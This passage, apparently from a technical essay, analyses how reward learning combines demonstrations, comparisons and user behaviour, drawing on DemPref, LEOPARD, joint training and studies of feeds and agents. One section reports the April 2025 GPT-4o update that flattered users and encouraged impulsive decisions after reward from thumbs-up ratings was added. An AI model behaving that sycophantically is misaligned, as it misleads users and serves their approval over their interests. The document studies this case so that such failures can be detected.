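A less obvious problem with the formula in step 1 is that it omits the logit's denominator, which sums over all the movements the person could have made and depends on θ. Suppose the arm can move at speed 1, 2 or 3, and the person demonstrates speed 1. With $\mu_D$ at 1, the full logit makes this demonstration 7.4 times as probable if she dislikes speed (θ = −1) as if she likes it (θ = 1). Without the denominator, only $\exp(\theta)$ remains, and the robot infers at odds of 7.4 to 1 that she probably likes speed, even though she chose the slowest option.

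If speed is measured relative to its average, as −1, 0 and 1, the error in the example disappears, because the missing sum is then the same for both values of θ. A developer who uses this formula should centre each feature on its typical value across the available movements. Otherwise the demonstrations may move the estimate of θ in the wrong direction, and the comparisons would first have to correct that error.

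Demonstrations and comparisons can also genuinely conflict. Both DemPref papers cite earlier research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. Suppose an assertive reward and a timid one start out equally likely, each of five demonstrations multiplies the odds in favor of the assertive reward by $e$ (about 2.7), and each comparison answer divides them by the same factor. After the demonstrations, the odds are about 148 to 1 in favor of the assertive reward, and the robot needs five comparison answers to bring them back to even. If the developer cuts $\mu_D$ to a fifth of its value, one answer is enough.

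A low $\mu_D$ limits the damage, but it treats a steady difference as noise. It also gives less weight to everything else in the demonstrations, including habits that people would be happy for the car to copy. Partial pooling would instead give only assertiveness a separate weight in the demonstrations. This would be easy to add to DemPref because its reward is a short weighted sum.

### Ranking demonstrations above the agent

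*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, an algorithm based on automatic rankings. It ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does and deliberately bad ones below. LEOPARD trains a neural network as the reward, and it also accepts comparisons between short clips of behavior and any rankings among the demonstrations.

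Every item in a ranking then counts as one logit choice, from a set made up of the item and everything ranked below it:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\mu_j\, r(\xi))}{\exp(\mu_j\, r(\xi)) + \sum_{\xi' \text{ below } \xi} \exp(\mu_j\, r(\xi'))}$$

The index $j$ lets each ranking have its own scale factor. Suppose demonstration A ranks above demonstration B, both rank above two attempts by the agent, and the current rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0. With a scale of 1, the model gives A a 61% chance of being chosen from all four and B a 58% chance of being chosen from the remaining three. The agent's attempts are not ranked against each other, so the model includes no choice between them. A comparison is a ranking of two clips, so the same formula applies.

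LEOPARD avoids listing every possible behavior in the denominator by using only the behavior it has stored. Training runs in eight rounds. In each, the agent acts, a simulated judge compares clips of its behavior, the reward network trains on all the feedback so far, and the agent trains on the new reward. Demonstrations therefore influence the reward until training ends, whereas a system that imitates first and learns from comparisons afterwards may lose what it learned from them.

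Brown and colleagues explain why each good demonstration has to rank above the agent's current behavior individually. Suppose the agent currently does A, and someone demonstrates B and a better behavior, C. If the demonstrations only have to beat A as a group, a very high reward for C is enough, and B can end up with a lower reward than A. If the agent can only reach C by passing through something like B, it then stays at A.

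The rankings can still be wrong. In one of Brown and colleagues' test tasks, the agent's early attempts were sometimes as bad as the bad demonstrations, so the researchers had to drop the ranking between the two. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does, however good its later behavior gets.

Noise can also vary within a ranking, as it did for Bradley and Daly's bus commuters, but LEOPARD uses one scale factor for a whole ranking. LEOPARD could use different factors for demonstrations and comparisons, but its training procedure doesn't estimate them.

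If both sources get the same factor, length determines how reliable each is assumed to be, because rewards add up over time. In two of the four test tasks, a full run lasts 1,000 steps and a clip lasts 32. If one behavior is better by 0.05 a step, the gap between two clips is 1.6, and the predicted chance that the judge chooses the better one is 83%. Between two full runs, the gap is 50 and the predicted chance of a mistake is practically zero, so demonstrations are treated as almost error-free because they are long.

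Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss (the negative log-likelihood) falls below ln 2, about 0.69, the learned reward agrees with every ranking used to train it. This guarantee can't apply when the rankings contradict each other. If one label puts A above B and another puts B above A, those two labels alone add at least 1.39 to the loss.

Their experiments contain no conflict between sources either. Agents trained on the true reward produced the demonstrations, a computer ranked them without error, and the simulated judge followed a logit model based on the same reward. The scores below use the true reward and are averaged over 16 runs. The mixed version received half as many comparisons as the version that used only comparisons, and half as many demonstrations as the version that used only demonstrations.

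| Method and data | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, good demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations first, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| First stage of that sequence, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

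Mixing comparisons with demonstrations worked better than demonstrations alone in two tasks and worse in the other two, but all four differences are smaller than two standard errors. Brown and colleagues call these results mixed and noisy. The mixture still seems like a sensible hedge for someone who doesn't know which source will fail. In Cliff Walking, for example, the agent learned almost nothing from comparisons alone.

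LEOPARD beat the usual sequence by a wide margin, but the last row of the table makes that less impressive. The first stage of the sequence, given all the demonstrations and no comparisons, did better than the complete sequence in every task. Perhaps the comparisons erased what the agent had learned, or half the demonstrations were too few, or the sequence needed better tuning. In any case, a method that gets worse when half its demonstrations are swapped for comparisons is an easy opponent. In Cliff Walking, its first stage also beat both the mixed and the demonstration-only versions of LEOPARD. (Those Cliff Walking scores exclude runs with disastrous falls, including seven of the 16 runs behind the sequence's score of 1.)

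### Training a language model on both at once

The standard recipe for language models is a sequence too, in which comparisons alone determine the reward. Li and colleagues fit the reward to both data sets instead. They look for the reward $r$ that maximises

$$L(r) = w\;\overline{\ln \pi_r(y)} \;+\; \overline{\ln \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)}, \qquad \pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\lambda)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,\exp(r(y')/\lambda)}.$$

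The bars stand for averages, over demonstrations in the first term and over comparisons in the second. The model $\pi_r$ is what reinforcement learning would produce from reward $r$ with penalty weight λ. So fitting the first term means finding a reward that would train a model to be likely to write what the demonstrators wrote. The loss weight $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count in the fit.

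The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. The language model trains for a while on the current reward.
2. It writes its own answer to a prompt for which a demonstration exists.
3. The reward model raises its score for the demonstration and lowers its score for the language model's answer, in proportion to $w$.
4. It also raises its score for the preferred answer in a comparison and lowers its score for the rejected one.

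Step 3 resembles an automatic ranking, except that the increases and decreases cancel on average once the language model writes like the demonstrators, so the reward stops changing. LEOPARD would still train the reward to rank the demonstrations highest.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of joint training over the usual sequence with an example of two equally good answers. In 100 demonstrations, people wrote each answer 50 times. In ten comparisons, six favored A. With λ at 1, the sequence first trains the model to give each answer half the time, then multiplies the odds of A by 6/4. The model then gives A 60% of the time, the same share as in the ten comparisons, despite the 100 evenly split demonstrations. Joint training pools all 110 choices, so its model gives A 51% of the time. The sequence likewise gives too much weight to the demonstrations when there are only ten of them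 and 100 evenly split comparisons.

The example assumes that the model should choose A as often as people would. Suppose A is the better answer and people pick it 70% of the time in both sources. A jointly trained model also picks A 70% of the time, reproducing people's mistakes, while training in sequence multiplies the odds from the two sources and raises the figure to 84%. Most developers would prefer 84%. But this is a side effect of training in sequence, and a developer can produce it deliberately by training a final model on the joint reward with a smaller penalty.

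In most of the experiments, joint training did better than the usual sequence. With a language model of about one billion parameters, 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, joint training scored 1.17 on a separate reward model, against 0.71 for the sequence. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. The extra comparisons improved the sequence's score much more than joint training's, so the advantage may shrink further with more comparisons.

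The "demonstrations" in that test were not written as examples. They were answers that labellers had already preferred in comparisons from the same data set, so the two sources were unlikely to disagree.

The contribution of demonstrations was clearer in experiments with simulated robots, which Li and colleagues trained on 10,000 high-quality demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons between poor and mediocre behavior. For a hopping robot, the average score was about 2,350 for the rejected behavior, 3,020 for the preferred behavior and 3,560 for the demonstrations. The comparisons included nothing as good as the demonstrations, so a reward fitted to them alone has to extrapolate to judge good hopping. Joint training significantly outperformed sequential training in these experiments. Demonstrations filled a gap in the comparison data, much as transport planners use surveys to fill gaps in data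 on observed choices.

The largest test used Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that is small by the standards of late 2026. The demonstrations were 208,000 dialogues from the UltraChat data set, and the comparisons were 61,100 pairs from the UltraFeedback data set. Li and colleagues couldn't run their usual reinforcement learning algorithm on a model of this size, so they used the reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers and trained the language model on those pairs. Joint training averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for direct preference optimization and 59.5% for the starting model.

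More than half of the lead over direct preference optimization came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. All six benchmarks have right answers, so scores on them are weak evidence of whether people like what the model writes.

The joint reward model also picked the better answer slightly more often on a standard test for reward models, 72.6% of the time against 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. All of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both chat categories. The demonstrations seem to have improved the reward model's accuracy on reasoning but not on conversation, though a single pair of reward models is weak evidence.

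Zeng and colleagues repeat these results in their October 2026 review, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, and treat the usual sequence as the special case of joint training where $w = 0$. Five of the review's nine authors also wrote the joint-training paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They also note that a commercial model generated UltraChat and that GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The largest comparison of joint and sequential training therefore used no human demonstrations or human preference labels.

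### What the starting model does to the demonstrations

In the joint objective, a demonstration's probability depends on both the reward and $\pi_0(y)$, the probability that the starting model writes $y$. In choice modelling terms, $\ln \pi_0(y)$ is a fixed alternative-specific constant for each possible answer, so the reward only has to account for how the demonstrators' answers differ from the starting model's.

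This causes trouble when the starting model $\pi_0$ has already learned to imitate the same demonstrations. If it imitated them perfectly, a reward of zero for every answer would fit the demonstrations best, even if the writers preferred some answers to others, because $\pi_0$ would already reproduce what they did. The comparisons would still favor some answers over others, and the demonstration term would counteract them. It would discourage the model from moving away from the writers' style, which may be useful but isn't the same as learning what the writers wanted.

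The Mistral experiments were in this position, because the starting model had already trained on UltraChat. But it can't have learned to imitate the demonstrations perfectly. When Zeng and colleagues started from the same model and learned a reward from UltraChat demonstrations alone, with the model's own answers as the rejected ones, the model's score on a test of multi-turn questions rose from 5.37 to 6.60. Demonstrations contribute less to the joint reward the more thoroughly the starting model has already learned to imitate them, so a developer who wants to know what her demonstrators value is better off starting with a model that has not trained on their work.

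### Why tuning the loss weight does not correct the scale

Developers can easily confuse a loss weight with a scale factor because both seem to control how much the model relies on a source. Doubling the loss weight $w$ has the same effect as including every demonstration twice in the data. The scale factor determines how large a difference in reward the model infers from a given pattern of choices.

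The joint objective shows where each one acts. The scale factor for demonstrations is $\mu_D = 1/\lambda$, since that is what multiplies the reward inside $\pi_r$. In step 3 of the algorithm, a demonstration $y$ changes the reward in the direction

$$w\,\mu_D\,\Big(\nabla r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_r}\big[\nabla r(y')\big]\Big),$$

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the reward model's parameters. The weight $w$ appears only at the front, where it makes the step larger or smaller. The scale factor appears there too, but it also determines $\pi_r$, and therefore which answers the model writes and when the two terms in the bracket cancel. (Li and colleagues omit the $\mu_D$ at the front, which amounts to using a different $w$.)

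To see what this means for the estimates, return to the developer weighing quality, speed and safety, whose comparisons have a scale of 1 and demonstrations a scale of 0.25. Suppose that every choice is between two options that differ by one unit in a single attribute. Quality comes up only in the comparisons, speed only in the demonstrations, and safety equally often in both. If she assumes a scale of 1 for everything and tunes $w$, she gets:

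| | Quality | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale of 1 for both, $w$ = 0.01 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Scale of 1 for both, $w$ = 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Scale of 1 for both, $w$ = 100 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Scale of 0.25 for demonstrations, $w$ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The estimated speed weight is the same for every positive $w$, because only the demonstrations provide information about it and multiplying their log-likelihood by a positive number does not move its maximum. The mistaken trade-off of eight to one between quality and speed therefore remains whatever $w$ the developer picks. The estimated safety weight does change with $w$, between the value the comparisons imply and the value the demonstrations imply. A low $w$ gets safety nearly right, so a developer who checked only safety would think she had solved the problem.

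A developer may have good reason to give a source less weight in the loss if it contains many near-copies, or if she thinks it is biased and wants to limit the effect of that bias on the shared estimates. But the weights people use in practice are hard to interpret this way. Li and colleagues describe $w$ as reflecting the relative size of the two data sets. Since both loss terms are averages, giving each choice equal weight in the Mistral experiment would require a $w$ of 208,000/61,100, or about 3.4.

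For a simplified version of their method, which drops the separate reward model, they tried weights of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gave benchmark averages of 63.5%, 63.8% and 64.3%. With a weight of zero, this version becomes direct preference optimization, which scored 63.2%. Their main comparison uses 0.0001, at which each demonstration counts about 34,000 times less than it would in a plain joint likelihood. One reason such small weights can work is that a demonstration is a sequence of hundreds of word choices, so its log-likelihood is far larger in magnitude than a comparison's. However, they chose $w$ by what scored well, and a good score doesn't show that the trade-offs in the reward are right.

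Another difficulty with Li and colleagues' version of joint training is that λ sets both the assumed noise in the demonstrations and the penalty that keeps the trained model near its starting point. If a developer lowers λ to let the model move further from its starting point, she also lowers the assumed noise, even if she has no reason to think her writers were more consistent. She could avoid this by using one value in the demonstration likelihood and another when she trains the final model.

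### Estimating the scale and looking for disagreement

Ghosal and colleagues estimated scale factors in a calibration phase, but the algorithms in this section don't:

| | Scale for demonstrations | Scale for comparisons | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemPref | Set by hand | Fixed at 1 in the 2019 version | None |
| LEOPARD | Allowed for, no estimation step | Allowed for, no estimation step | Follows the amount of data |
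| Joint training | 1/λ, set by hand | Fixed at 1 | Tuned by hand |

These methods also don't include a test of whether the two sources agree. Such a test would be easiest to add to DemPref, because it has few weights. A developer could fit it to demonstrations alone, comparisons alone and both together, then run the likelihood-ratio test, but she would first need to put the missing sum back into the demonstration formula.

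Language models would need something cheaper, and the joint objective suggests a possibility, although none of these papers tries it. Suppose the developer has already fitted a reward to comparisons and keeps it fixed. The value of $\mu_D$ that makes the demonstrations most probable is the one at which

$$\overline{r(\text{demonstrations})} = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_r}\big[r(y')\big].$$

She trains several models on the reward, each with a different penalty, and finds the one whose answers score the same on average as the demonstrators' answers. The inverse of that model's penalty is the estimate of $\mu_D$. Choice modellers do much the same when they first fit a model to the survey data and then use its index to estimate the scale of the trip records.

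Say the starting model's answers average 1.0 on the labellers' reward and the demonstrations average 1.6. Training with a λ of 4 raises the model's average to 1.2, and a λ of 1 raises it to 1.6, so $\mu_D$ is 1. If the demonstrations averaged only 0.7, no positive scale would fit, because training on the reward can only raise the average. Noise alone can't explain an average below the starting model's, since completely random choices would correspond to a scale of zero. The writers may have been short of time or skill, or the reward may overrate something, such as length, that the writers sensibly left out.

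If the starting model has already imitated these demonstrations, the two averages will match before any training, and the estimated scale $\mu_D$ will be zero however careful the writers were. The estimate will also be too small if the trained models have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward, because their inflated scores will make the averages match too early. Even a positive $\mu_D$ doesn't prove that the sources agree, since writers can follow the reward on average while ignoring parts of it. Repeating the calculation for different kinds of prompts would help. If the scale is near 1 for coding questions and negative for medical ones, for example, the developer can then read the medical answers herself to look for the problem.

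## Conflicts between what users say and what they do in AI systems

Labellers and demonstrators work for a developer and rarely live with the results, but many AI systems now learn directly from users, who do. An agent that books flights can follow a user's instructions or infer what she wants from her past bookings, and the two methods may lead it to choose different tickets. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy her a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which she wanted to avoid but did not think to rule out.

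### Choices and instructions in a lottery experiment

Ellis and Huang compared the two sources in an experiment on risky choices. Their 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair offered a sure sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and they could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Their bonuses could depend on what an agent picked for them, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

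For each participant, the researchers set up two agents using the language model Claude Opus 4.5. One was given the participant's first 13 choices and the other was given her instructions, and both predicted which option she would choose in each new pair. The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time and the agent with the instructions 71%, a small but statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). An agent given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time.

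Two choices from the more difficult pairs were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions. Two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. Two difficult choices probably suffice because there is little to learn about each person. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's choices, with one parameter for risk aversion and a logit error, and it predicted 75% of the later choices.

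Chatbot answers differ in many more ways than lotteries do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Most people had rated answers in only about six conversations. Adding personal information to a model of everyone's ratings made it at most 0.13 percentage points better at predicting which answer a person would rate higher. Switching to a better model of everyone's ratings, without personal information, improved predictions by 1.11 points. An agent may therefore learn a lot about someone's attitude to risk from a few choices, but very little about how she likes her emails written.

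Ellis and Huang think the instructions did worse because people find their preferences hard to put into words. To check, they had Claude write instructions from each participant's 13 choices. An agent that read these AI-written instructions was right 73% of the time, about as often as the agent that saw the choices. The AI-written instructions were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the participants' own.

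This shows that a text can hold nearly all the useful information from 13 choices. It is weaker evidence that participants knew what they wanted and failed to express it, because Claude wrote its instructions from their behavior, not from anything they had said. In a second check, the two agents' accuracy differed less when a participant's own instructions resembled Claude's, but the similarity explained only about 1% of the variation. Accuracy also depends on who writes the instructions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them and made the predictions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with participants' own instructions.

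### Who did better with instructions

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for the rest. Luck could easily produce this split, so it doesn't show that more than a quarter of people should write instructions. The agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, or about three of the 13 for each person, and exactly one agent was right each time. The agent with the choices was right in roughly 57% of these disagreements. If that rate were the same for every participant and each disagreement were independent, this agent would still score higher for only about 48% of people, lower for 30%, and the same for 22%.

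Some differences between people do seem real. Several questions tested for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people take a sure sum over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard expected utility theory the preference should not change. Among participants who never showed such a reversal, the two sources did about equally well. For each reversal a participant showed, the lead of choices over the other source grew by 1.5 points.

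Participants also chose which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out better, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the agent based on their choices would have been right 62% of the time. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often fail to recognise what works for them. That may be too harsh, since nobody could have foreseen a result that depended on luck in three or so questions. But the participants were certainly overconfident. Those who picked the agent based on their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their choices greatly overestimated its advantage.

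### What later choices can and cannot test

The experiment measures success by later choices, which favors behavior over statements. Some of the new questions were slight variations on old ones, so an agent that had seen the old answers could often repeat them. Repetition cannot fully explain why choices did better than statements, because their advantage was about as large on the questions about reversals, where the probabilities were new.

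A more basic difficulty is deciding which to trust when someone's choices conflict with her own rule. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes a smaller sure sum. In the experiment, her instruction is counted as the mistake, though she might say the choice was. Choices had their largest advantage over instructions among people with many reversals, who are also the most likely to have made choices they would not defend. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe, and the data fit that explanation too. They accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes her statements differ from her behavior.

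The agents also read the choices and instructions as text. Nobody trained a reward model on either source, so the result is weak evidence about which would produce a better one. It is more relevant to how people use agents now, with a page of instructions and some history in the prompt.

When a user's instructions conflicted with her behavior, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang link this to differences in how the two companies train their models, though they did not test that explanation. A user who switches between the models may therefore get an agent that gives her instructions a different weight, without anyone telling her.

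### When the measures do not match

Some apparent conflicts between statements and behavior come from measuring them differently. The people in Chen and colleagues' data said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as being factual, creative or safe, before they rated any answers. The researchers first measured these qualities from the text of the answers, for example by counting numbers and names to measure how factual an answer was. By these measures, people who said they cared more about a quality did not reward it significantly more on average (p = 0.30).

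The researchers then measured each quality by how strongly other participants thought a language model displayed it. By this measure, people's ratings did follow their stated priorities. People who said they cared about facts gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, even though they did not rate answers higher for containing more numbers.

The survey also had no question about length, which mattered most to the ratings. Longer answers received much higher ratings, but length mattered less to people who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations. These concrete requests thus predicted how people would rate answers, while their rankings of abstract qualities did not. (Chen and colleagues call the ratings revealed preferences, although a rating is itself an answer to a question.) A developer who finds that users say they want facts but give longer answers higher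 ratings should first check whether users take length as a sign of thoroughness.

### Feeds that learn from behavior

Social media feeds have ranked posts by user behavior for years, and they provide the best evidence that behavior can be a worse guide than what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

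Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Yet the algorithm succeeded by one measure of behavior, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with it than without it.

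The audit uses survey answers as its standard and the lottery experiment uses later choices, so each design favors one source of evidence. Their results do not contradict each other. Milli and colleagues show that time on the site is a poor guide to what users say they want. This would not trouble a company that cares only about time on the site.

The preference a user's action reveals depends on what she was choosing between. Someone who replies angrily to a post preferred replying to scrolling past, but the post was already in front of her, so her reply does not show whether she was glad to see it. Following an account is much closer to a choice about what to see.

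Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a pattern that fits this distinction on the same platform, by then renamed X. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Other behavior matched to very different degrees:

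| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when people argue with posts they object to, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, which leads to more arguing. They have not tested this causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. Still, the table is a good reason to treat different behaviors as separate sources. Likes and reposts could be combined with survey answers in a single reward much more safely than replies could.

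People also cannot click on what they never saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of logs from a mobile news app. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among the interests they had listed. Shuffling the lists between users would still have produced a figure of 62%, so the match is less impressive than it looks. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where placement may matter as much as a reader's interests. Park warns platforms against using clicks alone to measure preference.

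Park's other main measure compares each user's listed interests with the three categories she clicked on most. The score is the number of categories in both lists divided by the number in either, and it averaged 0.23. This probably exaggerates the conflict. Someone who lists nine interests and clicks mainly on three of them scores only 0.33, though none of her clicks contradicts her list. The average was also higher, at 0.31, among users with at least ten clicks.

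Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to react to eight posts in a mock feed, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more. The coins partly address the objection that people can state preferences without giving anything up, because giving more coins to one post left fewer for the others.

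The study cannot show how common the gap is, because it had only 20 participants and Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people without a gap. They also told participants to react to the mock feed instinctively, which may have widened the gap. In interviews, participants arranged posts into a feed for an imaginary user and mostly found the result more satisfying than one ranked by engagement. But because they were arranging it for someone else, they may have been deciding what people ought to read. Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking, two of them on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company.

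### User feedback in the training of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

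The weight given to users' ratings can determine whether training encourages flattery, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose, using invented figures, that the primary reward subtracts 0.2 for a flattering answer and a reward fitted to users' ratings adds 0.5. If the ratings get 20% of the weight, the net reward for flattery is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06, so training discourages it. If they get 40%, the net reward is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08, so training encourages it.

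This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI does not report what effect each would have had alone. The case is also not a clear conflict between words and actions, because a thumbs-up is closer to an opinion than to a purchase, although it comes from the person who received the answer.

The conflict was between users' immediate reactions and more considered judgments. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. The company released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

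### Testing whether two reward models agree

Methods from choice modelling may help to handle such conflicts, although this is an inference and none of the studies above tested it. A developer can start by cross-forecasting, which means checking how well a reward model trained on what users say predicts what they do, and vice versa. Economists do the same with surveys and purchases.

She trains one reward model on labellers' comparisons and another on users' choices, with the same number of pairs for each. She then tests both models on held-out pairs from both sources, separately for each kind of prompt. The results might look like this invented example:

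| Share of held-out pairs predicted correctly | Coding | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' pairs, by the labeller model | 75% | 75% |
| Labellers' pairs, by the user model | 72% | 54% |
| Users' pairs, by the user model | 65% | 65% |
| Users' pairs, by the labeller model | 63% | 48% |

Both models predict the users' pairs less accurately, but this may only mean that users' choices are noisier. Comparing the two models on the same pairs is more useful. On the labellers' coding pairs, the user model scores 22 points above guessing and the labellers' own model scores 25. On their personal advice pairs, the user model scores only 4 points above guessing. The two groups therefore seem to want much the same from code but different things from advice. As before, training two models on separate halves of one source would show how large a difference chance produces.

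*WildReward* (2026) reports half of such a test. Reward models trained on people's reactions in ordinary chatbot conversations did as well as conventional reward models, or better, on benchmarks of annotated preferences. This suggests that users and annotators want many of the same things. The reverse test, in which a model trained on annotations predicts users' reactions, would show how much of what users want is missing from the annotations. An average over a whole benchmark can also hide a conflict about one kind of prompt, as it would in the table if coding questions greatly outnumbered requests for advice.

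Held-out pairs contain few of the unusual answers that reinforcement learning finds, so the developer should also generate many answers to each prompt, take the one that the user model scores highest, and score it with the labeller model. If the labeller model scores it lower than a typical answer, the two reward models disagree about the kind of answer that training would produce. This check could catch flattery, for example, since the answers that the user model scores highest would contain more of it than the average held-out pair does.

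Meta uses a related warning sign for the chatbots described in *CharacterFlywheel*. Before releasing a new version, its developers measure how often their reward models rate it above the old one, on prompts from the public and on prompts from internal testers. For version 12, this was 70.7% of the time on public prompts and 43.7% on internal ones. After release, the version barely changed how many people used the chatbots, and those who did used them 2.9% less. The developers now treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign of overfitting, and try to keep both below 65%. The comparison needed no new data to reveal a problem, but it applies one set of reward models to two kinds of prompt, so it does not test whether testers and the public have the same preferences.

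### What to share and what to keep separate

Where the models agree, the developer can fit one reward to both sources and give each its own scale factor. Where they disagree, she needs source-specific terms, like the bias terms in the joint likelihood for comparisons and demonstrations:

$$r_{\text{labellers}}(y) = r(y) + b_{\text{labellers}}(y), \qquad r_{\text{users}}(y) = r(y) + b_{\text{users}}(y)$$

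If both $b$ terms are unrestricted neural networks, the data can't determine the shared reward $r$, because adding any function to $r$ and subtracting it from both $b$ terms leaves all the predictions unchanged. The developer therefore has to restrict the $b$ terms. She might allow them to depend only on a few named features, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user, and assume for each feature that one of the sources is unbiased. In the GPT-4o case, that would have meant assuming that the primary reward was unbiased about flattery and using a term in the users' equation to account for the difference.

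A reward model trained on data from ordinary use also needs a term for whether people respond at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with an answer and still not copy it, and that some answers are more likely than others to draw a response. Suppose 10% of people react to a joke and 60% of those reactions are positive, while 2% react to a piece of working code and 90% of those are positive. The joke gets a positive reaction 6% of the time and the code 1.8%. A model that treats silence as dislike would score the joke higher, even though a larger share of the reactions to the code are positive. Modeling the chance of a reaction separately from the chance that it is positive removes this error, although people who react may still differ from those who don't.

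### Choosing which source the system follows

When the two equations differ, someone has to decide which one the deployed system will follow. This decision makes the earlier dispute about predicting choices and serving someone's interests a practical matter.

Existing systems handle conflicts between stated and revealed preferences in different ways. Meta's developers train their chatbots with annotators' preferences as the main reward and predictions of user behavior as a supplement, because they find behavior too noisy to rely on more heavily. But they judge whether each release is an improvement by how much people use it.

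*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that gives priority to what users say they want over what they watch. Users of YouTube Shorts write down what they want to see more of or avoid. The extension then simulates viewing behavior to steer YouTube's algorithm, and adds and removes videos itself. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, 49.3% of the videos matched what users had said they wanted, compared with 20.3% for a version that users had to operate by hand. Those videos also took up 58.7% of viewing time, compared with 21.0%. People watched what they had asked for once it was available, so their earlier viewing may have depended on what YouTube offered as much as on what they liked. This evidence is only suggestive because the trial was small and split its participants into two groups.

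Whether an agent should follow what a user says or what she does seems to depend on the task. If she wants it to handle routine purchases as she would, her past purchases are a sensible guide, and the lottery experiment supports using them. If she has written that she wants fewer gaming videos, she probably wrote it because she habitually watches them, so an agent that followed her viewing history would defeat the purpose of the instruction. When the stakes are high, the agent can ask her about the conflict. It might tell her that she asked for the highest average payment but took the safer lottery in eight of 13 cases, and let her correct either her stated goal or her choices.

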